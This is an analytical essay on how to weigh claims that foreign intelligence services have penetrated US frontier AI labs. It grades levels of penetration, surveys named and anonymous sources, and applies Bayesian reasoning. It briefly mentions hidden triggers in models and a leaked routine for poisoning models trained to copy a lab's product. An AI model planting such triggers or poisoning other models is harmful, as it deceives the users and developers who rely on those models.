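# How to weigh anonymous and insider claims that US AI labs have been penetrated by foreign spies

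## What it means to say that an AI lab is penetrated

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report that the company Gladstone AI published in April 2025, says that all US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. A footnote adds that other powers have probably got in too, and that the report singles out China because it is a hostile country with the talent, the energy and (for now) the chips to compete in AI.

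Former lab employees, investors, security commentators and unnamed officials have made similar statements, mostly without evidence that an outsider can check. How much such a statement should change anyone's mind depends first on what it asserts, and the Gladstone sentence is vague about that. Penetration means covert access to a lab's people, premises, networks or secrets by or for a foreign state. The term covers anything from a junior employee passing office gossip to a consulate to the theft of a complete model, which would let a rival government run the best American AI on its own machines.

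Journalists described the report differently. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* presented it as a warning about weak security, which can exist whether or not spies have got in. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that Gladstone had "uncovered" the penetration of all the labs, although the same article gave interviews as the basis. The word "uncovered" turns a judgement of probability ("almost certainly") into a discovery.

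### What a foreign service would want from a lab

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". A lab can keep them in one place, on servers it guards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that whoever holds the file can immediately run the model and adapt it with no further research. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so someone could steal a lab's weights without anyone noticing, as SecurityWeek observed in 2024.

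China may not want to use stolen weights. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Chinese incentives to steal American AI are "mixed". The Chinese authorities worry that a model carries its designers' worldview, or a hidden trigger that its developers could set off. Code that leaked from Anthropic gave them some reason to worry, because it contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product.

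Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. A single secret may be spread across code, design documents and chat messages, with part of it only in a researcher's memory. Some secrets fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. RAND found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to guard.

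A thief who gets such a secret has no model to run, but can use it to build better models, possibly for several generations. This works only if the thief already has chips, data and good engineers. The gain can still be large. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals a model's weights also gets some of the methods behind it.

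A third target is a lab's plans, such as what it will train next, how far a project has got and which deals it is considering. People make these plans in meetings, so a spy can learn them by listening. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that people there discussed matters including proprietary research, technical progress and strategic decisions. A recorder in that room could capture plans and algorithmic secrets, but not model weights.

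A spy may also want to know about the staff, including who works on what, who trusts whom, and who has debts or relatives abroad. This knowledge is mainly useful for reaching the other targets, and a spy can gather much of it without touching the lab. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee and as a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The group had to know whose names the experts would trust, but it didn't have to get into Anthropic to do this. Anthropic has also warned investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

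### Six levels of penetration

The levels below run from least to most serious. Some examples come from other kinds of company, and some only partly fit their level.

1. Targeted: a foreign state is trying to get in, or preparing to. Anthropic wrote in the same filing that people seek jobs there under false identities (a state may or may not stand behind any one of them).
2. Attempted and blocked: someone made a definite attempt and it failed. Harris and Harris mention a Chinese hacking group that sent OpenAI employees spear-phishing emails, which are messages written to fool a particular person, and they mention no break-in that followed.
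3. A single limited breach: an intruder gets in once, reaches a small part of what the lab has, and goes no further. A hacker took internal details from OpenAI in 2023, and the public learned of it a year later. OpenAI took the hacker for a private individual, so the case shows the size of such a breach and says nothing about states.
4. A recruited or planted insider: an employee works for a foreign state, which either approached the person on the job or sent the person to get the job. At Twitter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, insiders passed private information about users to Saudi Arabia.
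5. Lasting access to networks or people: the foreign service can come back for more. Harris and Harris cite the Chinese state-backed hackers who infiltrated major US broadband providers.
6. Weights stolen: a foreign service has a working copy of a model that the lab never released to it. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that this was happening regularly.

RAND also uses numbered levels, from 1 to 5, but they grade a lab's defences. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3. This is evidence about what a capable attacker could do. It makes each of levels 3 to 6 on the list above somewhat more likely, but it doesn't establish that any of them has happened.

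Evidence for one level is often not evidence for the next. If a lab catches a hundred false applicants, we know that it attracts them and that its recruiters can spot some, but not how many, if any, got through. A blocked attempt is also hard to interpret, because it shows both that an attacker was interested and that a defence worked, at least on that route and that day.

The more serious kinds of penetration differ in what they give a spy access to. An intruder on a staff discussion forum does not necessarily have access to the servers that hold the weights. The Twitter insiders could look up user accounts, and a spy in a lab's communications office would learn a good deal about plans but almost nothing about training methods. Even years of access to a lab's email, which would reveal most plans and many algorithmic secrets, might not give a spy any of the weights. Conversely, a spy can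 steal weights without an insider or lasting access, so a lab that has convincingly ruled out both has not ruled out the theft.

Distillation does not count as penetration. It means training a model on another model's outputs, which a company can collect as a customer, with no access to the other company's weights or staff. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have accused China-based AI companies of distilling US frontier models. This may still be theft, as people sometimes call it.

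### Which labs, when, and for whom

Claims about the same level of penetration can still differ in how many labs they cover. "All of our frontier labs" is a much stronger claim than "at least one of them". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four labs and that each has an 80% chance of having a foreign insider. If the four cases are independent, the chance that all four labs have one is about 41%, and the chance that at least one does is above 99%. The cases are probably not independent, since the same foreign services target all four labs and researchers move between them. This raises the chance that all four have an insider towards 80%, but never above it. Someone who knows one lab well still has to guess about the others.

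It can also be unclear what period a claim covers. Harris and Harris wrote in the present tense in April 2025, but granted that most labs had improved their security somewhat since their previous report, in early 2024. Since then OpenAI has hired an FBI veteran to run corporate security and has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, as Constantin relays from the Financial Times. These changes don't prove that the labs are free of spies now, but a claim about 2024 may not describe them today. How much the date matters depends on the level of penetration. Lasting access can end when a lab finds the intruder or the insider resigns, whereas a spy who has stolen a model's weights still has them, though the model becomes outdated.

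The hardest ambiguity to settle is whether a state gave the orders. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that the complaint against Alfozan charges him with intercepting oral communications and does not allege spying. But prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that he may have wanted to help his own business or a foreign government, "or both".

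In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* gives the reason as insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted to having no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation should not be presumed complete, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If the accusation is true, whether the device in the conference room counts as penetration depends on whom he acted for. OpenAI had a foreign state's insider (level 4) if he acted for Riyadh, but only a serious security failure if he acted for himself.

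Courts can sometimes settle whether an insider was working for a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that one of the former Twitter employees was guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government. Other cases are less clear. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, which are distinct from the Chinese Communist Party but may later share what they have with it.

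### Prior, likelihood ratio and false-alarm rate

Once a claim has a definite meaning, probability theory provides a rule for how much hearing it should change a person's belief. The prior is the probability the person gives a statement before hearing the claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the claim if the statement is true, divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of hearing it if the statement is false.

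The rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. In this form the rule reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds that a thief is at a car on any given night are 1 to 999. The car's alarm sounds on 90% of nights with a thief and, because of cats and lorries, on 3% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30, so when the alarm sounds, the odds of a thief rise to 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. That is roughly thirty times the earlier probability, but an owner who ignores the alarm will still be right about 97 times in 100. If the alarm instead sounded on 60% of nights without a thief, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5. The owner would then learn very little from hearing it, even though it would still sound on 90% of nights with a thief.

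The likelihood ratio for a claim depends on the statement being tested, which is why the six levels matter for the arithmetic. A well-placed engineer might say that a lab "is penetrated" because the weights have been stolen, but also because of one suspicious colleague or one breach two years ago. If the statement is "a state has stolen the weights", those lesser events count as false alarms and lower the likelihood ratio. If it is "something at level 3 or above has happened", they count as hits, so the engineer's claim is stronger evidence. For "foreign states target this lab", the claim hardly matters, because the prior was already close to certainty.

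## Who has said that the labs are penetrated, and in what words

In March 2024 Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote on X that he assumed "all such American AI labs are fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code right now". Few people have used stronger words about the labs under their own name, but he was arguing about something else at the time.

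Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, describes a quarrel between Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI. Khosla praised the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI, which anyone may download and change. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, the labs need strict vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards, but he saw the opposite. He wrote that a Chinese intelligence service could get in by bribing the cleaners to stick USB dongles into laptops. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that Andreessen concluded the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately.

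Andreessen then added, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He explained that AI is maths and not nuclear weapons, that companies of every size should be free to pursue it, and that the state should not take them over. These are objections to the Manhattan Project comparison and to nationalization, not to the claim that China was downloading the labs' code, so it is unclear whether he took that claim back too. Confino treats the thread as a thought exercise, and Hetzner treats it as mostly a jab at OpenAI's turn away from open source.

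Andreessen probably does think the labs are easy to get into, because he holds that view of software companies in general. In *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*, a conversation published by Cowen, he called such companies "very easily penetrated", again citing janitors and a USB stick. He was arguing that hiding code protects it badly and that publishing it works better.

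Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads from every American lab, taken literally, would mean lasting access (level 5) across the whole industry. He called this an assumption and offered no evidence beyond the cleaning crew, which is an example of how someone could do it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP", which is a claim only about weak security. OpenAI did not immediately respond to either reporter.

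### Claims from inside the labs, 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, began collecting statements from lab staff in 2022. They later reported that by early 2024 they had heard that nation-state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, that flimsy measures protected other critical secrets, and that executives at some top labs shut down researchers who asked for better security.

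Theft of weights is level 6, and nobody has made a more serious claim about the labs. The claim is also one of the least detailed. "Regularly stolen" is the brothers' summary, and they quote no insider on the point. They do not name a lab, model, thief or date, or say how many insiders told them this or whether any of those insiders had seen traces of a theft.

They do quote one researcher directly, who said staff liked to joke that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab", since spies were "probably" watching everything they did. If the joke is meant seriously, it describes lasting access. It is decent evidence that people in one lab thought their security was poor, but much weaker evidence that anyone was spying on them, because staff who merely assumed they were being spied on would tell the same joke.

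By June 2024 Edouard Harris was making the claim himself. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying, without the researcher's "probably", that what the United States develops is "just being stolen on a routine basis". The details the brothers gave the newspaper were about carelessness. They described staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and people who ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. To protect their sources, they would not say which lab had which problem.

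An insider told the brothers that a security official at one lab had ruled out Chinese theft there because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The brothers found this naive, since a thief could keep stolen work hidden. The official's view is the closest the article comes to a lab's own verdict, but it passed through at least two people before it reached the newspaper.

Google DeepMind answered that it takes security seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department, which had worked with Gladstone on the investigation, said the company's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might use. Neither Google DeepMind nor the State Department said whether anyone had stolen anything.

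The best-known former employee to speak about the subject is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. Harris and Harris write that he had criticised the company's security in an internal memo and was fired allegedly for leaking sensitive information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had thought OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said OpenAI later named the memo as a reason for firing him. The alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

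OpenAI said that raising concerns had not led to Aschenbrenner's departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* links the incident he described to the 2023 breach, which OpenAI had not made public because the hacker took no customer data. OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined. But Aschenbrenner placed the incident after a memo he wrote as an employee, so either one account is wrong or they are about different events.

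Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, also from June 2024, says that the leading labs are handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". The phrase suggests that China is already collecting them, but he doesn't say, there or in the memo as he describes it, that he knew of a foreign service getting in. He was in a position to judge the security, and he claimed that it was bad. People who cite him as a witness to penetration are crediting him with a claim he did not clearly make.

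### The Gladstone report of April 2025

*America's Superintelligence Project* calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and is the source of most of the other insider claims. Harris and Harris spent twelve months on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at top labs, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, special forces operators, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024, the brothers joined former special forces operators on a visit to a data center that housed AI hardware for a big cloud company.

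The report leaves nearly all of these people anonymous and replaces parts of the text with rows of asterisks. The brothers randomized the length of these gaps so that readers can't use it to guess the missing words. They told TIME that an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House. Many of the gaps are in passages about ways to attack or defend a data center, and the brothers say sources asked them to withhold some of these methods. One gap hides a lab's name, and another, several lines long, comes right after the sentence on Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Readers of the public version can't rule out that some of the redacted text contains evidence of penetration, but they can't count the redactions as evidence.

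The number 100 is a poor guide to how many people think the labs are penetrated, because many of those interviewed were experts on other subjects, such as power supply, export controls or law. The brothers write that they know "from dozens of sources" that lab security falls short. Their next sentence is about penetration and cites one person, a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence, who judged that the CCP had almost certainly penetrated all the labs, and severely. He gave no public grounds for this. He added that legislators would push for much tighter controls if they understood how far foreign nationals might have compromised the labs.

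Elsewhere the report quotes a former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, who said that if legislators knew "how compromised [redacted AI lab] might be", there would be an appetite to shut it all down. According to a footnote, he wanted to move the most sensitive work out of the companies, not to close them. He and the former defense official, who said something very similar, may be the same man. His phrase "might be" leaves open that the lab is not compromised at all.

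In a footnote, a former OpenAI researcher objects to the brothers' suggestion that lab executives underrate foreign espionage. He said OpenAI's leaders don't underrate it but don't care, because the government will at most slap them on the wrist. In his words, they "know the CCP has probably penetrated them". He added that this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of what they were thinking. Shortening the footnote to "OpenAI knows that China has penetrated it" would drop the word "probably" and hide that someone outside the leadership was guessing at its beliefs. The footnote shows only that one former employee considers penetration likely, at a level he doesn't specify.

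The most concrete statement comes from a former senior intelligence official, who told Harris and Harris of non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely accessible to university students there. If the account is right, it describes at least a limited breach (level 3). Harris and Harris do not report what the research was about, who took it or when. They offer the account as an example of the effect of Chinese espionage on AI, so the research presumably concerned AI, though perhaps not Google's best models.

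The brothers also told TIME that they had learned from national security officials and data center operators about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data center, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME names neither the company nor the attackers. This too is level 3 if a state was behind the attack.

Much of the remaining testimony is about weak security. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model. The other, which testers had found, would in his assessment have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. Together, they could let someone reach the weights and take them. He said staff had flagged the problems to the security teams and to management, which did nothing about them for months, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. Harris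 and Harris comment that if the news had reached them, adversaries such as the CCP had probably heard it too. That is plausible, but adversaries could have known about the flaws without exploiting them.

A specialist who had worked on state hacking operations pointed to several past security failures in software libraries that leading labs rely on, and attributed them to either foreign intelligence services or accident. In 2020, as independent researchers, the brothers were already getting updates on labs' confidential training runs through friends and contacts. This may be the report's best evidence that secrets leak, because the brothers saw it themselves. But these secrets leaked to two curious outsiders, and a foreign service would have had to enter the same circles to get them.

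Harris and Harris conclude that "we should assume that the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets" of the US labs because, they say, the secrets are not hard to steal. This rule makes sense for designing a secure government project, the subject of their report, even if the probability that China has the secrets is only moderate, because wrongly trusting a leaky lab would do so much harm. But a forecaster needs an estimate of that probability, which the rule does not provide. Harris and Harris also assume that Beijing has passed the secrets on to Chinese AI companies, though they admit they have no specific information about which ones.

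OpenAI told TIME, "It's not entirely clear what these claims refer to, but they appear outdated", and added that its board oversees a rigorous security program. TIME prints this reply directly after the two flaws, and it is about the company's security practices. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that a foreign state had penetrated it. TIME also asked Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He pointed out that criminal gangs had hacked their way to the intellectual property of the chip company Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs. Allen was describing China's capability and did not say that it had penetrated a lab.

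### Commentators in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Josh Steinman, a former member of Trump's National Security Council staff, said on a podcast that "OpenAI is completely penetrated by multiple intelligence agencies", and had been for a while. Steinman runs Galvanick, which sells security for industrial infrastructure and AI systems. The episode's page, Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Galvanick CEO Josh Steinman*, lists foreign spies in tech companies among the topics. Zero Hedge spread the quotation in *Ex-Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI 'Completely Penetrated' By Multiple Spy Agencies*.

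Steinman's claim covers fewer labs than Andreessen's but more spies. The words "completely" and "for a while" put it at level 5. He said he would bet "a large amount of information" on it but gave no odds. The Zero Hedge article opens with a weaker claim, that he warned several states are likely *targeting* OpenAI, which is level 1. The supporting material is Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and the 2023 breach at OpenAI, neither of which shows several agencies inside the company. Steinman advised companies to be careful about whom they hire and where they put them. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

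Ben Horowitz, the other founder of a16z, reached a similar conclusion by looking at whom the labs employ. a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026) summarizes his argument that Google and OpenAI have so many Chinese nationals on staff that they could never have kept secrets, and that it was "a delusion" to think otherwise. The wording comes from the firm's blurb for a recording, so Horowitz may have put it differently. The argument is again a case for open models, since there is little point in keeping models closed if their secrets will get out anyway.

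The claim includes no specific leak. The Chinese state can put pressure on some employees through their relatives in China, and Harris and Harris quote intelligence veterans who describe such pressure in detail. But knowing how many employees a service could pressure does not tell us how many it has pressured, or how many gave in. The claim is best read as one about weak security.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military and intelligence agencies, has said less than either of them. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026) reports that he called Chinese spying on US tech firms "a huge problem" and singled out the developers of large language models. This shows that he thinks the spying is serious, but not that he thinks it has succeeded at any particular lab. The column's paraphrase, that Beijing is "racing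 to penetrate" these labs, also describes an attempt rather than a success.

The columnist goes further than Karp and finds it hard to believe that Beijing has not embedded operatives in the industry. The main argument rests on the case of Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, a Californian suburb of 56,000 people, who agreed to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. The columnist reasons that if Arcadia was worth an agent, OpenAI must be. This is a fair point about Beijing's motives and reach, and it might reasonably raise someone's prior. But the columnist cites nothing seen or heard from a lab, so the argument is not testimony. It is also weak evidence that Beijing has succeeded, since a service can want an agent in a lab much more than in a suburb and find it much harder to place one.

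### Officials and former officials in 2026

On 21 July 2026, several former officials publicly discussed the labs at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on new threats since the attacks of September 11, 2001. AI was one of several topics. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes four of the officials.

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security advisor in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, and that the fight against terrorism had drawn away the people who track China's efforts to embed spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the targets had widened, especially to private companies. Seth Jones,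 a former official of the US Special Operations Command, said that many individual states are poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying.

In Defense One's account, none of the four said that a foreign service was inside a lab. McMaster came closest, but he was talking about efforts to place people in American firms in general. The headline's word "targeting" is therefore accurate. All four men gave their names and had held posts in or close to national security, and they claimed much less than Andreessen or Steinman. For a forecaster, their statements mostly confirm level 1, which was hardly in doubt, and somewhat support the view that the government would be slow to notice anything worse.

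An unnamed former CIA official went beyond this in October, telling CNBC that the bugging case at OpenAI was "probably the tip of the iceberg". ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Alfozan, the engineer in that case. The official implied that there are many more hidden cases but didn't specify what kind. If Alfozan worked for a foreign state, which no court has found, the remark suggests other recruited or planted insiders (level 4). If he acted for himself, the other cases could involve employees who spy for money or for their own ventures. It is also unclear whether the official meant OpenAI, the AI labs or American technology companies as a whole.

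In November 2026 the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed threats, returned to a more cautious claim. Constantin reports him saying that states target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries.

### How many of the claims assert penetration

The table sorts the claims by the most natural reading of their words. Claims of weak security have their own row because weak security is not a level of penetration.

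| Level claimed | Who claimed it | What they offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Weights stolen | Lab insiders, 2024 | Nothing published |
| 5. Lasting access | Andreessen; the researcher with the joke; Harris and Harris; Steinman | An assumption; a joke; interviews and known hacking cases; a proposed bet |
| 4. Recruited or planted insider | The Splice Today columnist; the former CIA official | A comparison with Arcadia; the OpenAI bugging case |
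| 3. Limited breach | The former senior intelligence official; the sources on the data center theft | Events without names or dates |
| Penetration, level unclear | The former defense official; the former OpenAI researcher in the footnote | A professional judgement; a guess |
| 1. Targeted | Karp; the House witnesses; Strider's chief executive | General knowledge of Chinese or state espionage |
| Weak security only | Musk; Aschenbrenner; the former OpenAI researcher on the two flaws; Allen; Horowitz | Experience inside OpenAI in two cases, otherwise general argument |

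Counting the House witnesses as one source, eleven of these nineteen claims come from sources who say or imply that someone has got in, and eight are only about targeting or weak security. Some placements are debatable. Harris and Harris never define "penetrated", and their claim is at level 5 because they also speak of routine theft. The former CIA official's remark would move down to level 1 if read as a general warning, and the data center theft would drop out if ordinary criminals committed it. With both changes, the split would be nine to nine.

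Only the two claims at level 3 describe particular events. The people who made the sweeping claims, about all the labs or about complete penetration, described no event inside a lab that an outsider could investigate. The people with the most specific knowledge of a lab, Aschenbrenner and the researcher who described the two flaws, spoke about its defences. Seven of the eleven claims of penetration, including both at level 3 and the one at level 6, reached the public through the Harris brothers.

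## How the speakers could know

A belief that a foreign intelligence service has penetrated a lab can have four sources. The speaker may have seen the intrusion or its traces, heard about it from someone who did, inferred it from the lab's weak security, or inferred it from a rival state's motive and skill. Many speakers combine these sources, and few say which they relied on.

Seeing an intrusion means, for example, noticing a login by an employee who was asleep at the time, or a very large file being sent to an unknown server. This is the best evidence that something happened, and it often establishes the level too. It is weaker evidence of who did it, since a state's hackers can look like criminals or a lone amateur. Some thefts also leave no trace. Harris and Harris point out that laser microphones can pick up talk in city offices. Lab researchers told them that in a ten-minute conversation,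 experts could pass on an insight that makes training ten times more efficient. If a security team finds no traces, that is therefore some evidence against the theft of weights, but little evidence against the theft of ideas.

A second-hand account can be nearly as good as a first-hand one if few people have passed it on and the details survive. A former national security executive told Harris and Harris about a power cut at a Berkeley student dormitory. The Chinese students panicked, he said, because they had to check in at set times and feared for their relatives at home if they missed a check-in. The dormitory's resident adviser told counterintelligence staff, and the story reached the brothers through the executive. It may well be true, but a reader can't ask how many students there were or whom they reported to, and it isn't about lab employees. Retelling also tends to drop how the first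 person knew. "States regularly steal the weights" could have started with someone who saw a theft or someone who thought thefts must be happening.

Weak security can show that an intrusion would be easy, and perhaps that nobody would notice it, but not that anyone has tried. When Harris and Harris visited a data center with former special forces operators, the operators quickly found a way to knock out a facility worth over $2 billion for less than $30,000. The brothers do not report that anyone has done this. Sabotage is riskier for a state than spying, because everybody notices it, but the example shows that a cheap and easy attack may never have been carried out.

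A rival with motive and skill is likely to be trying to penetrate AI labs, and to succeed somewhere. Harris and Harris mention that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened encrypted customer data in the cloud. This is good evidence of the hackers' skill, but it doesn't show which AI labs they have entered, if any.

### The argument from weak security

Most of the sweeping claims seem to rest on one argument, though hardly anyone sets it out in full:

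1. The labs are poorly defended.
2. A capable foreign service wants to get in.
3. Such services usually succeed against poorly defended targets.
4. So a foreign service is in.

The premise that the labs are poorly defended has the most direct support, because former employees have described the defences from experience. Several researchers told Harris and Harris in 2025 that security had improved somewhat over the past year but could not withstand an attack by a state. The premise still needs a date and a target, because security changes over time and a lab may guard its weights carefully while letting staff discuss training methods in public.

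A capable service almost certainly wants to steal a lab's plans and algorithmic secrets. It is less certain to want the weights, since China's incentives to use stolen models are mixed. But even a service that wants to get in may not make it a priority. The strictest level in RAND's scale of defences is meant to withstand "top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. A service with thousands of targets can't assign its best people to all of them, and a lab that would fall to the best team might hold out against an ordinary one.

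The weakest premise is that such services usually succeed. Nobody outside the services knows their success rate. The public record omits the thefts that no one noticed and most of the attempts that failed, so it could mislead in either direction. "Usually" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to single attempts or to a series of them. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a service makes ten independent attempts, most attempts fail, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. A patient service may therefore get in eventually even if it usually fails. But this makes likely only a single breach at some time (level 3), whereas the conclusion, "is in", describes lasting access now.

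Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener gives the first premise a 90% chance of being true, the second 95% if the first is true, and the third 80% if both are true. Multiplying these gives about 68%, which is a minimum because an intelligence service could also get into a well-defended lab. The conclusion is therefore more likely than not, and it is reasonable to believe it on these grounds. To reach 95% by this argument alone, the three premises would have to average about 98%.

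Suppose this listener, already at 68%, hears a well-known investor announce that the labs have been penetrated. If the investor reached this view through the same argument, he would have announced it whether or not any spy had got in, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 68%. Suppose instead that the claim comes, perhaps in exactly the same words, from someone with access to a lab's investigations, who would have a 50% chance of making it if it were true and a 5% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the listener should go from 68% to about 96%.

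A speaker who only infers that a lab has been penetrated can still teach a listener something about the facts behind that inference. Someone who thought the labs were well guarded should change their mind on hearing of the two flaws at OpenAI. A former government hacker may also know much better than most people how often such operations succeed. But the listener should count this information only once. If the flaws have already raised their estimate of the chance of a breach, they shouldn't raise it again when the same speaker adds that the Chinese are surely inside.

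### "Just my guess"

It can be hard to tell which kind of claim one is hearing. For example, the former OpenAI researcher in Harris and Harris's footnote said the company's leaders neglect security because doing it properly would make them lose the race. He called this "just my guess", but went on to say, "But they aren't idiots, they know the CCP has probably penetrated them".

Strictly, the guess covers only the leaders' motives. The remark about penetration comes after it and sounds firmer because it uses the word "know". But the reason he gives is that the leaders aren't idiots. If a security team had reported a break-in, the leaders would know about it however clever they were. So he seems to picture them inferring the penetration, which suggests that he inferred it himself. "Probably" fits this reading, since people who have seen a breach don't usually say that it probably occurred.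 His claim that the CCP could easily get in later fits too, because it is a point about weak security.

Nothing in the footnote suggests that he had heard of an actual incident and was protecting someone, though it's possible. He gives only an insider's opinion that OpenAI's security was bad and that its leaders lacked a reason to fix it. A reader who already believed both should barely change their estimate of the probability of penetration.

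### What each kind of speaker normally sees

Researchers see code, experiments and their colleagues' habits. The researcher who described the two flaws at OpenAI said the company had logged one of them in its internal documents and Slack channels, where he could learn of it. Researchers don't normally see server logs or investigation files, and a company that suspects an employee has good reason not to tell other employees. Researchers are therefore good witnesses to weak security, but they are usually inferring when they talk about spies.

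Security staff see the logs, the alerts and the suspicious job applicants, so they are the most likely to notice a theft of weights, though they may not be able to tell who did it. Harris and Harris write that the labs do not get regular threat updates from the intelligence agencies. No one who has publicly claimed penetration is known to have worked on a lab's security team. The one lab security official whose view became public ruled out Chinese theft, but that was also an inference.

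Executives get summaries, which should cover any serious incident their staff detect and the lawyers' view of it. OpenAI's board, for example, heard about the 2023 breach. An executive who said "we found them" would therefore be an excellent witness. If the executive said only "I assume they're in here", they would still know more about incidents than a researcher would, but perhaps less about the state of the code.

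Investors meet a company's founders and see its accounts, presentations and risk warnings, but not its security logs. An investor could learn of an intrusion if an executive confided in him. Andreessen and Horowitz have not said that anyone did, and both supported their claims with general reasons that an outsider could have thought of.

A government counterintelligence officer can learn that an American company's research has turned up in China without knowing how it got there. The former senior intelligence official who told Harris and Harris about unpublished Google research in Chinese universities may have been in this position. Officials see much less of what goes on inside the labs. Harris and Harris note that US agencies aren't allowed to spy on American companies, and a former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". So the government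 might know that something leaked but not from where, while the lab has found a hole in its defences but can't tell who used it. Former officials also normally lost their access when they left the job.

The Harris brothers do not fit any of these groups. They saw some weak security at the data center themselves, but they relied on what other people told them about spies penetrating the labs.

### How intelligence services grade reports

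Intelligence services often have to judge sources whose stories they can't check. NATO rates such reports on the Admiralty scale, which defence and security organisations have used since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). Each report gets a letter for the source, based mainly on how often it has been right before, and a number for the information, based mainly on how likely it is given everything else known. An officer should choose the two separately, so that information from a reliable source can still be rated unlikely.

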